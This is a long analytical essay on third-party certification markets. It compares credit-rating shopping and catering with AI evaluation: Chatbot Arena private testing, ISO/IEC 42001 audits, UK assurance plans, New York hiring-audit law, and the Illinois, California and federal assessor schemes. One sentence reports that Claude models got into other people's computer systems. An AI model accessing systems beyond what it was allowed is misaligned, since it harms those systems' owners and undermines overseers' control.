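Evidence from other markets suggests that the effect of competition depends on who enters. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became *more* informative after S&P began to compete with the established rater, A.M. Best. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government bond ratings from 2000 to 2016. It finds that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. The agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business weakened as regulators put more pressure on them.

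Who pays a competing agency may also matter. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, mention a finding that S&P's corporate ratings improved under competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. But investor funding doesn't guarantee good conduct. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Notes Progress, Room for Improvement at Credit Rating Agencies* (2013), the SEC barred Egan-Jones in January 2013 from rating asset-backed and government securities as a recognised agency for 18 months, after finding that it had made wilful and material misstatements.

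### How risky loans became AAA securities

The least accurate ratings of the 2000s were on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells slices of the pool, called tranches. Losses hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice can be fairly safe even if many of the loans aren't. A rating agency has to decide how much of the pool can safely go into the AAA slice. The bank wants that slice to be large, because investors pay more for it.

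*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the AAA share that one leading agency's model allowed with the share the agency approved, for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft found that the agency departed from its model in the bank's favor 84% of the time and added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. It also found that the deals that did worst on the model got the largest increases. For the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, and the agency approved 69.4%. For the top fifth, the model allowed 85.3%, and the agency added almost nothing.

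The agency later downgraded the deals with large adjustments more than the others. If analysts had made those adjustments because they knew something good about a deal that the model left out, such as an experienced manager, the deals should have done about as well as the rest. Manager experience and insurance didn't explain the adjustments either. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had kept to its model and its own published default standard, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

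The agency's employees could have known that its assumptions about new deals were too favorable. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two of the agency's departments. The staff who rated new deals used more favorable assumptions than the staff who monitored deals afterwards, and the deals with more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

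Griffin, Nickerson and Tang examined 2,790 CDOs and found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than slices rated by only one. If issuers were shopping among honest raters, the opposite should be true, because a security with two AAA ratings would have passed two honest tests and should be safer. Investors evidently believed it was, since they accepted lower yields on CDOs with two ratings. Issuers also weren't generally keeping one favorable rating and hiding the other, since 84.7% of the AAA money that either agency rated had ratings from both.

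In the better explanation, which Griffin and colleagues call *catering*, the stricter agency gives way when the issuer threatens to shop. They had both agencies' assumptions for 716 deals, and the estimated chances of default for the same deal differed by 30% on average. Yet the agencies nearly always arrived at the same AAA rating. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P went about 7% beyond its own model. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's went about 3.5% beyond its own. The agencies didn't discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was prepared to accept.

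Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a ratings team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that a banker refused by one agency "could easily take their business to another". When he turned down one particularly questionable deal, the banker went elsewhere and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

Benmelech and Dlugosz's evidence gives more support to the shopping account. They found that slices rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were *more* likely to be downgraded. However, their data stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, and they call their evidence only suggestive. Shopping and lowered standards probably both occurred, since an agency gives in to a client only if the client can leave. The difference matters for certifying AI systems because publishing every result would deal with a seller who picks the best result from honest certifiers, but it would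 do much less about certifiers who all lower their standards to keep the same client.

### The board that never picked a rater

New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, tried something close to Bolton and colleagues' proposal in June 2008. The three big agencies agreed to charge for their initial review of a mortgage security even if the bank then went elsewhere, and to disclose which deals banks had shown them. Until then, a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret.

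Senator Al Franken wanted to go further and have a board choose the rating agency for each new structured security. Researchers in Gujarat were testing random assignment of pollution auditors at about the same time. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to study Franken's idea and to set up an assignment system unless it found something better. Inside Mortgage Finance covered the SEC staff's report in *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). According to the law firm Orrick, the staff set out three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing information, or other ways of paying agencies. The staff recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in 2013. The SEC left the board out of its main package of rules for rating agencies in 2014.

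A board that assigned rating agencies to deals would have had to reward accuracy, because an agency that gets work whatever its record has little reason to improve. That would have been difficult, since it can take ten years to find out whether a rating on a ten-year bond was right. But the SEC could have tried assignment on a small share of deals and compared the results.

The rule on sharing information remained in force. An agency may take a bank's payment to rate a structured security only if the other recognised agencies can get the information about the deal. A rejected agency can then publish its own opinion, which makes a bad rating harder to hide. By late 2012 some agencies were publishing unrequested comments on their rivals' ratings, and smaller agencies had gained significant business in some kinds of security, according to *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*.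 But in 2013 SEC staff still found that agencies were not independent enough of concerns about market share, ThinkAdvisor reported.

American regulators also began to undo the policy of 1936. The SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies* page lists proposals to remove references to ratings from its rules, so that investors would use a rating only if they found it useful. The European Union has instead required issuers of structured securities to get two ratings since 2013. That requirement is not very reassuring, because the double-rated CDOs performed poorly.

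Inaccurate ratings eventually cost the agencies money. They had long argued that ratings were opinions, which the American constitution protects as free speech, but S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings from before the crisis, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. These settlements came eight to ten years after the agencies collected the fees. Issuers still choose and pay their raters, and lawmakers who want several IVOs to compete for AI developers' business would create a similar market.

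### Twenty-seven versions of a Meta model

In AI, the best-documented case of something like rating shopping involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from who beats whom. A model 17 points ahead of another should win about 52% of their contests.

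*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the organisers let some developers test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Academic laboratories had none, perhaps because nobody had told them that private testing was possible.

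To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. The gap was well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. When they entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

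It is less clear how much a developer gains from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for twenty in another, which can't both be right for the same set-up. As a rough lower limit, if the margin of error is 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Any further gain would have to come from real differences between the versions, and choosing the version that people prefer is a good way to develop a product. But the public doesn't see the scores of the other 26 versions.

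Private testing also gives developers data. With three versions on the leaderboard instead of one, Singh and colleagues collected 19.4% of the requests instead of 5.9%. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% leaderboard data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. CDO designers had a similar advantage. The agencies gave them the rating software, so they could adjust a deal until it passed. A seller who can run the test without limit can tune a product to it and doesn't need to shop for a better rating.

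The paper's contributors disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after suspecting that visitors saw Cohere's models too rarely. They asked the organisers to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Ion Stoica, one of the leaderboard's founders, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The organisers argued that a developer who chooses to submit more models isn't treating anyone else unfairly, and that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because nobody outside can check them. The second argument is weak, because a list of anonymous scores would let readers discount the best one even if they could never try the other models. The organisers were more open to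 changing how often visitors see each model.

The leaderboard's organisers had already tightened their rules earlier that month, after Meta advertised a high score for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. The released version ranked around thirtieth. In September 2025 the organisers, by then a company, began selling evaluations to AI developers, so they may now have customers among the companies on the leaderboard.

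Whether sellers shop for AI certificates is harder to establish. Zeltser describes SOC 2 auditors who promise a fast and easy examination, a market in which sellers would benefit from shopping, and Brundage and colleagues proposed contract terms to guard against it. Neither documents a company that went to several AI certifiers and hid the failures. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because those versions were answering the public's questions on an open website. A company that failed two private assessments and passed a third would leave no such public record. The employer buying the hiring agent could still ask for a contract term requiring the seller to list every outside assessment it had started in the past two years and how each one ended.

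## Certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001

If the hiring agent's seller gave the employer such a list, the list would include the audit for the seller's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Unlike AIUC, the firm that issued this certificate answers to an accreditor.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls it "AI's first global trust mark" and lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies that now hold certificates.

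### From the committee to the certificate

The British Standards Institution (BSI) was the first certifier that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025. CEPA dates it to January 2026, probably because UKAS's statement was circulating then, for example in BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026).

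UKAS assessed BSI's technical ability and internal systems during and after a pilot. In the pilot, UKAS also watched certifiers carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. A certifier therefore needs a client before it can be accredited. BSI certified KPMG Australia in November 2024 and announced its first accreditation for the standard, from the Dutch accreditor, a month later.

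| Who | What they do | Who pays them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee | Writes the requirements | Mostly the members' own employers |
| BSI | Audits the company | The company |
| UKAS | Checks that BSI is competent and impartial | BSI |
| Accreditors from other countries | Check UKAS | The accreditors, through their association |

The assessed party pays at the second and third levels. BSI can't pay another British accreditor instead, because the government has appointed only UKAS, but it can go abroad. BSI (2026) added American accreditation in March and advertises all three of its accreditations. Review by three accreditors is reassuring, but a weaker certifier could also try several countries and advertise whichever accreditation it got, much as a bond issuer shops for a rating.

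UKAS judges certifiers mainly against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems. In July 2025, ISO added rules specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42006, which cover matters such as how to calculate audit time and when to suspend a certificate (ISO, 2025). By then, Schellman had already certified Workday, and AWS had held its certificate since November 2024. Accreditors had no agreed international text on what an AI auditor should know when those early audits took place, though the audits weren't necessarily worse for it. ANAB, the American accreditor, now includes ISO/IEC 42006 in its requirements, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

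The number of accredited certifiers is growing quickly. In autumn 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation, including Schellman, and twelve more applying. LRQA has since announced that it is accredited, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports that ISOQAR is too. In the United States, ANSI's undated page *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reports that 15 certifiers had applied, and the accounting firm Aprio (2026) has been accredited since April. Some firms are on both countries' lists, so the worldwide total is probably a few dozen.

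Certificates to ISO/IEC 42001 are harder to count. ISO's annual survey first covered the standard in its 2025 edition. According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, companies held more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates across all surveyed standards at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of these were for quality, environmental and workplace-safety standards. The remaining 330,000 or so cover AI and every other standard, including long-established ones such as information security, so AI's share must be small.

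The survey excludes certificates from unaccredited firms, but nothing stops such a firm from auditing a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issuing a certificate. BSI warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells accredited certification, but buyers can easily check for accreditation by looking for the accreditor's mark or searching UKAS's online register.

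### What the auditor looks at

To be certified, a company must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex to the standard lists 38 possible safeguards, on subjects such as the quality of training data and what to tell users. The company can leave some out if it gives reasons. It records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, which an employer would benefit from requesting along with the certificate.

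The first audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for the second stage, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documents. For the hiring agent, the auditor might pick three recent updates and ask who assessed the risks of each, what they found and who approved the release. The company must fix any serious gap before the certifier will issue a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter *surveillance audit* at least once a year and a fuller one before renewal.

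These audits take days rather than months. As a rough guide, the accreditors' guidance for ISO 9001, the much older standard for quality management, starts from about seven auditor-days for a company of 100 people. Each surveillance audit adds about a third of that, for a total of about twelve days over three years. Certifiers calculate the time for AI audits differently, so the seller's total may be higher. By comparison, METR spent nearly 140 working days on its first assessment inside Anthropic.

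The company also proposes the *scope*, the products, offices and activities that the certificate covers. AWS got its certificate for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Lokmat Times' *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management* (2025) describes a certificate for two offices, in Gurugram and Noida. A large company can sensibly start with a narrow scope, and an auditor should object if it leaves out something that the certified part depends on. But a sales page headed "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" rarely mentions the scope, which might not include the hiring agent.

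### How a certified company can ship an unsafe model

Suppose the agent is in scope and the seller accepts a gap of up to five percentage points between older and younger applicants' interview rates. The seller tests a new version, finds a gap of four points, records the result and releases the version. Older applicants lose interviews because of their age, but the seller has fully followed its own system. An auditor who samples this release will find a risk assessment, a test, a threshold and a signature, and will have no reason to object. The auditor can ask how the seller chose five points, but the standard contains no figure of its own.

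Anthropic has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, and its Claude models later got into other people's computer systems. Those incidents don't prove that the auditor made a mistake, because a management system is supposed to help a company notice and correct failures, and Anthropic did report the incidents. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as a guarantee that they wouldn't happen.

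Defenders of management-system standards reasonably reply that a test is useless to a company that can't act on it. If a researcher emails the seller that the latest update rejects nearly everyone over 55, somebody has to read the email, know which employers are using that update, and have the authority to switch them back to the old version even if the sales team objects. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks for such arrangements, which a tester with an account on the product never sees. Apollo Research made much the same point about frontier developers.

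Supporters also defend the standard as flexible. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI videos, told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes" such as the EU's AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology, while standards gave his company a structure for managing risks. A rule about processes does stay useful for longer than a rule about a particular model, because it lets the company decide the hard question of how much harm is acceptable.

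### Who writes the standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Those on the AI committee send experts, who draft the text in working groups. Most of these experts work for technology companies, consultancies, universities or government agencies, and ISO doesn't pay them. The committee must first reach consensus, which under ISO's rules means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point. The draft then goes to the national bodies, and at least 75% of those that vote must approve it (ISO, 2025).

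These rules make it hard for one company or one country to dictate a standard, and China's vote counts the same as Luxembourg's. But the final vote matters less than the several years of drafting before it. A large developer can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a charity for older workers would struggle to spare anyone. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that influence in ISO and IEC also depended on how well a country organised its companies at home. European firms, which usually had one clear national body to work through, tended to hear about proposals earlier than American firms and to have more say in them.

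Some national standards bodies try to correct the imbalance. BSI trains and supports volunteers who represent consumers on its committees, and lets the public comment on drafts. This helps, but a volunteer who attends a few meetings a year is still at a disadvantage to people who do standards work for a living.

The need for consensus probably also explains why the committee produced a standard for processes. Rival companies and dozens of countries can agree that a developer should assess its system's effects on people, but they would find it much harder to agree on the largest acceptable gap between two groups' interview rates.

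A job applicant who wants to know what the seller's certificate required has to buy the standard, which costs around 200 Swiss francs. ISO and its members sell standards to help pay for their work, and the income makes them less dependent on governments and corporate sponsors. Charging for a standard is reasonable when it specifies bolts, but harder to defend when the people affected aren't the ones who buy standards. AIUC, by contrast, publishes its requirements for free.

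BSI also has a conflict of interest, because it organises the British delegation, sells copies of the standard, runs training courses on it and audits companies against it. AIUC has a similar conflict, but BSI is only one of many members of the committee, and accreditation rules forbid a certifier from acting as a consultant on the management systems it certifies. UKAS checks whether BSI follows this rule.

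### Whether such certificates change conduct

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects. The nearest evidence comes from ISO 14001, the environmental standard, which has a similar design. A company sets its own environmental targets, and an auditor checks how the company manages them but doesn't measure its emissions.

In an encouraging 2005 study, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Law-abiding facilities might be keener to get certified, so they used a statistical model that first estimates which facilities join and then what effect joining has. They found that certified facilities spent about 7% less time in breach of the air rules. The effect is modest, but it is larger than what the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme achieved on pollution before it required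 outside audits.

A later study of more than 80,000 facilities in Mexico, by Allen Blackman and colleagues, was less encouraging. It found no evidence that ISO 14001 had a large or lasting effect on compliance. Facilities that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified, much like the dubious websites that bought TRUSTe's privacy seal. Enforcement by American regulators may explain the better results in the United States, since a management system can help a company obey a rule, but the company is more likely to try if somebody enforces it.

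Averages also hide a lot of variation between companies. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) surveyed certified facilities in the United States about how thoroughly they had put ISO 14001 into practice, and compared the answers with the facilities' environmental records. Some facilities used the system in their daily work, while others did enough to pass the audit and carried on much as before, which researchers call *decoupling*. The thorough facilities had better environmental performance, although all held the same certificate.

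Decoupling, in which a company has a management system on paper but doesn't follow it, would be easy in AI. A seller could ask a language model to write a risk assessment for every update, and an auditor who samples three of them might well be satisfied. An employer could check for this by asking when a risk assessment last delayed or changed a release, since a seller that follows its management system will probably have an example.

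The American result may apply best to harms that the law already defines. Clean Air Act permits limited what each facility could emit, and age discrimination law gives the seller of the hiring agent a fairly clear duty. A developer worried about a model deceiving its staff has no comparable rule to follow.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

If certificates for companies depend this much on the auditor's judgment, one remedy is to make sure that auditors are competent. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States, reports interviews with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. They broadly agreed that an AI auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much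 of each is needed and who should grant the qualifications. Some complained that standards narrow what auditors examine.

Groves and colleagues concluded that certifying auditors is "not a silver bullet". They recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since an auditor of bank software needs different knowledge from an auditor of social media. They also want the field to develop a strong ethical culture. Their definition of "third party" is stricter than ISO's. In their glossary, an assessor under contract to the company is a second party, even if it is a separate firm. BSI's auditors, and nearly every other certifier that a company hires, would therefore be second parties.

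Two months later DSIT, the British government's technology department, set out its plans in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, in a market worth about £1 billion a year, and admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear. It considered three ways to improve quality, but left the certification of AI products out of scope.

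| Option | Who or what gets the credential | Attraction | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional certification or registration | An individual auditor | Customers can see that a firm employs qualified people | Few courses or qualifications exist |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms would do the work in the same way | Slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
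| Accreditation | An assurance firm | UKAS vouches for its competence and impartiality | Few standards exist to accredit against |

DSIT chose to start with individuals. It judged the market too immature for the other two, and warned that certifying methods now might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. It also pointed to cybersecurity, where certifying a product under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off.

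Choosing to qualify auditors rather than certify methods is defensible, because a skilled auditor can learn a new test when the old one stops working. But the lack of agreed methods also makes it hard to set the auditors' exam, and DSIT accepted that a regulated profession would be premature. A qualification also doesn't change who pays the auditor.

ICAEW, the accountants' professional body in England and Wales, gives its view in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). Its head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, welcomed the attention to independence and ethics. She said existing assurance standards already apply to AI, though whether they are enough is open to debate.

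Progress has been slow. The government launched a consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists its tasks, which include a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need. The consortium is also working out what information developers should give their assessors. All three were still in progress in September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). DSIT had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in the spring, but it was apparently only opening for applications in September. But the National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement, which may help auditors more than a code of ethics if it produces repeatable tests.

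BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's founding members. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group and had already called for a register of AI auditors. BSI, UKAS and the Chartered Quality Institute also have an interest in how the profession develops, since between them they sell training, accredit certifiers and register professionals. The other members include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, but no trade union or group for people whom AI has turned down for a job. The government forecasts that the market will grow more than eighteenfold by 2035, while techUK's Sue Daley mentions sixfold growth over a decade.

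Private certifiers have started without the consortium. In August 2026, PECB (2026), a training and certification company, became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. An employer can expect a lead auditor certified by PECB to know the standard well, but should still ask whether the auditor has ever tested a hiring model for age bias.

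## American laws on who may audit AI

New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

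The auditor mainly calculates *impact ratios*. If the hiring agent recommends 30% of women and 40% of men for interviews, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age, so the audit doesn't help the 58-year-old applicant. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a discrimination lawsuit.

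Anyone capable of impartial judgment may do the audit, unless they helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of them.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report. The city's rules require an audit only if the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule people's judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. An employer that decides it doesn't has nothing to publish, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. In a related study, Lara Groves and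 others interviewed 16 people who worked under the law and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of them never reached the department. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work anyway, because rejected applicants rarely know what the software did.

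Most employers never published an audit, so better auditors wouldn't have solved these problems. But a register of auditors might have helped with enforcement. The city could have asked every registered auditor for a client list and investigated the large employers that weren't on any list.

### Regulatory markets

Newer American laws and bills give government a say in who does the auditing. Many draw on *regulatory markets*, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 and developed in a 2023 paper. Hadfield and Clark argue that officials know less about AI than the companies do and that detailed rules soon go out of date, but that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. Under their plan, the government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy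 oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would design their own tests and compete for clients, and the government would revoke the license of any that fell short.

For example, a legislature could set a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles for driverless cars. One private regulator might review the cars' software, another might ride in the cars, and a third might study data from the whole fleet. After a year, officials would count the crashes and withdraw the license of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit. A lax regulator could win clients by charging less and being easy to satisfy, but it would soon lose them. The officials wouldn't need to understand how the cars work.

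Credit rating lacked this last step, because the SEC recognised rating agencies but never set them a target for accuracy. The step also limits the idea to risks whose outcomes officials can count, such as crashes. They can't count the biological attacks that a model might one day make possible, so for risks like these they would have to judge the safeguards directly, using the expertise that the plan was supposed to let them do without.

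In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled ways of paying private regulators. They warn against rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies, because companies adjust their behavior to how hard the regulators look, which leaves regulators little reason to invent better tests. They recommend that the government pay a regulator unless it misses something it should have caught. Neither California's new law nor the main federal bill does this, since under both the company being assessed pays.

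### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual audits of developers that make the largest models and have revenue of more than $500 million a year. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the Illinois act's main terms. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor signs a report that describes any serious departures from the requirements and discloses conflicts of interest. Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a high-level summary.

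OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may have found it acceptable because the developer still writes its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can ask for the test results and their dates, and will catch a skipped test. A developer that promised only to "consider" testing would pass the audit without doing any.

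The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI, and the state doesn't license the auditors. Auditors will have to decide for themselves what a good audit is, much as the auditors of online platforms did under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### What was left of California's SB 813

California legislators have often proposed mandatory AI audits and then removed them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions of the state's 2025 laws on frontier models and companion chatbots required audits, but the final versions did not. As of July 2026, the state had not enacted an AI audit requirement.

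SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, took a voluntary approach. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, after legislators had removed most of what made it controversial.

| | 2025 version | July 2026 version | The law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in charge | Private organisations that the attorney general accredits | A seven-member commission | The Government Operations Agency, with advice from working groups |
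| Standards for AI systems | Each private organisation's own | A minimum tier and an advanced tier | No tiers; each IVO proposes its own methods |
| Effect in court | A presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care | An audit is relevant but doesn't decide the case | The same as in July |

Some published accounts of SB 813 are out of date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, describes the 2025 version and reports that the bill failed, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, but its summary still describes the commission.

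Dropping the presumption was probably wise. A developer with a certificate would have started any lawsuit with an advantage, so the certificate would have been valuable even if the audit behind it was poor. American bank regulators gave credit ratings a similar value in 1936. Under the final law, a court can consider both whether a developer had an audit and how good the audit was.

The loss of the two tiers is more regrettable. The minimum tier would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced tier would have let a developer show that it went well beyond that. A buyer could have compared two certificates in the same tier. Now each applicant for IVO status proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could approve the same hiring agent for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce had fairly criticized the commission, arguing that no seven people could know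 enough to set standards for hospitals, banks, power grids and everything else.

By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. The law already sets some of them. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. The IVO must be free of the company's control and have staff with enough technical expertise. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

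A ban on payment by results addresses the most direct kind of pressure. The IVO would get the same fee for an unfavorable report as for a favorable one, but after an unfavorable report the client could hire a different IVO the next year. Griffin and colleagues found evidence that credit raters gave in to this kind of threat.

The law also gives an IVO no right of access. Hiring one is voluntary, so a company can refuse to share its training records, and the IVO can either accept those terms or turn down the job. Each IVO must send the state an annual report on its methods, its governance and any changes in its funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report how many clients it approved or rejected, so it could approve every client for five years without legislators learning of it from these reports.

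AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who worked with Groves on *Going pro?*, told the publication that businesses would know better which assessors they could turn to. She called the laws a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction, though it would have preferred a federal requirement.

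*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Jerry McNerney's office, calls California's framework "first-in-the-nation", but Connecticut had already enacted a pilot that spring. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs over several years, and certification gives a company some help in court but not complete protection from liability. This makes certification more attractive than it is in California, but it also gives companies more reason to choose a lenient certifier. A pilot this small is a good way to find out how serious that problem is, provided the department records which companies the IVOs turned down and what happened to the ones they approved. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea, and Ohio has a bill.

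### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for licensing AI assessors is a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, a company's duties would depend on its size over the previous three years.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
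| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit by a competent third party | The yearly audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Question for the assessor | Did the company follow its own framework? | Is the framework good enough, and do the safeguards work? |

The IVO has the harder question to answer. That question addresses the main weakness of the Illinois law, because a developer couldn't satisfy a competent IVO by promising very little. The IVO would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

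An official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. The developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, while METR has no comparable right at Anthropic. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would list any serious restriction in its report. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

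The IVO would report to the official and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft the government hadn't seen. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix the problems, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. If the model later changed so much that the IVO's approval no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to report this. These deadlines come close to Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings lapse when their assumptions fail. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

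### How much risk is acceptable

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

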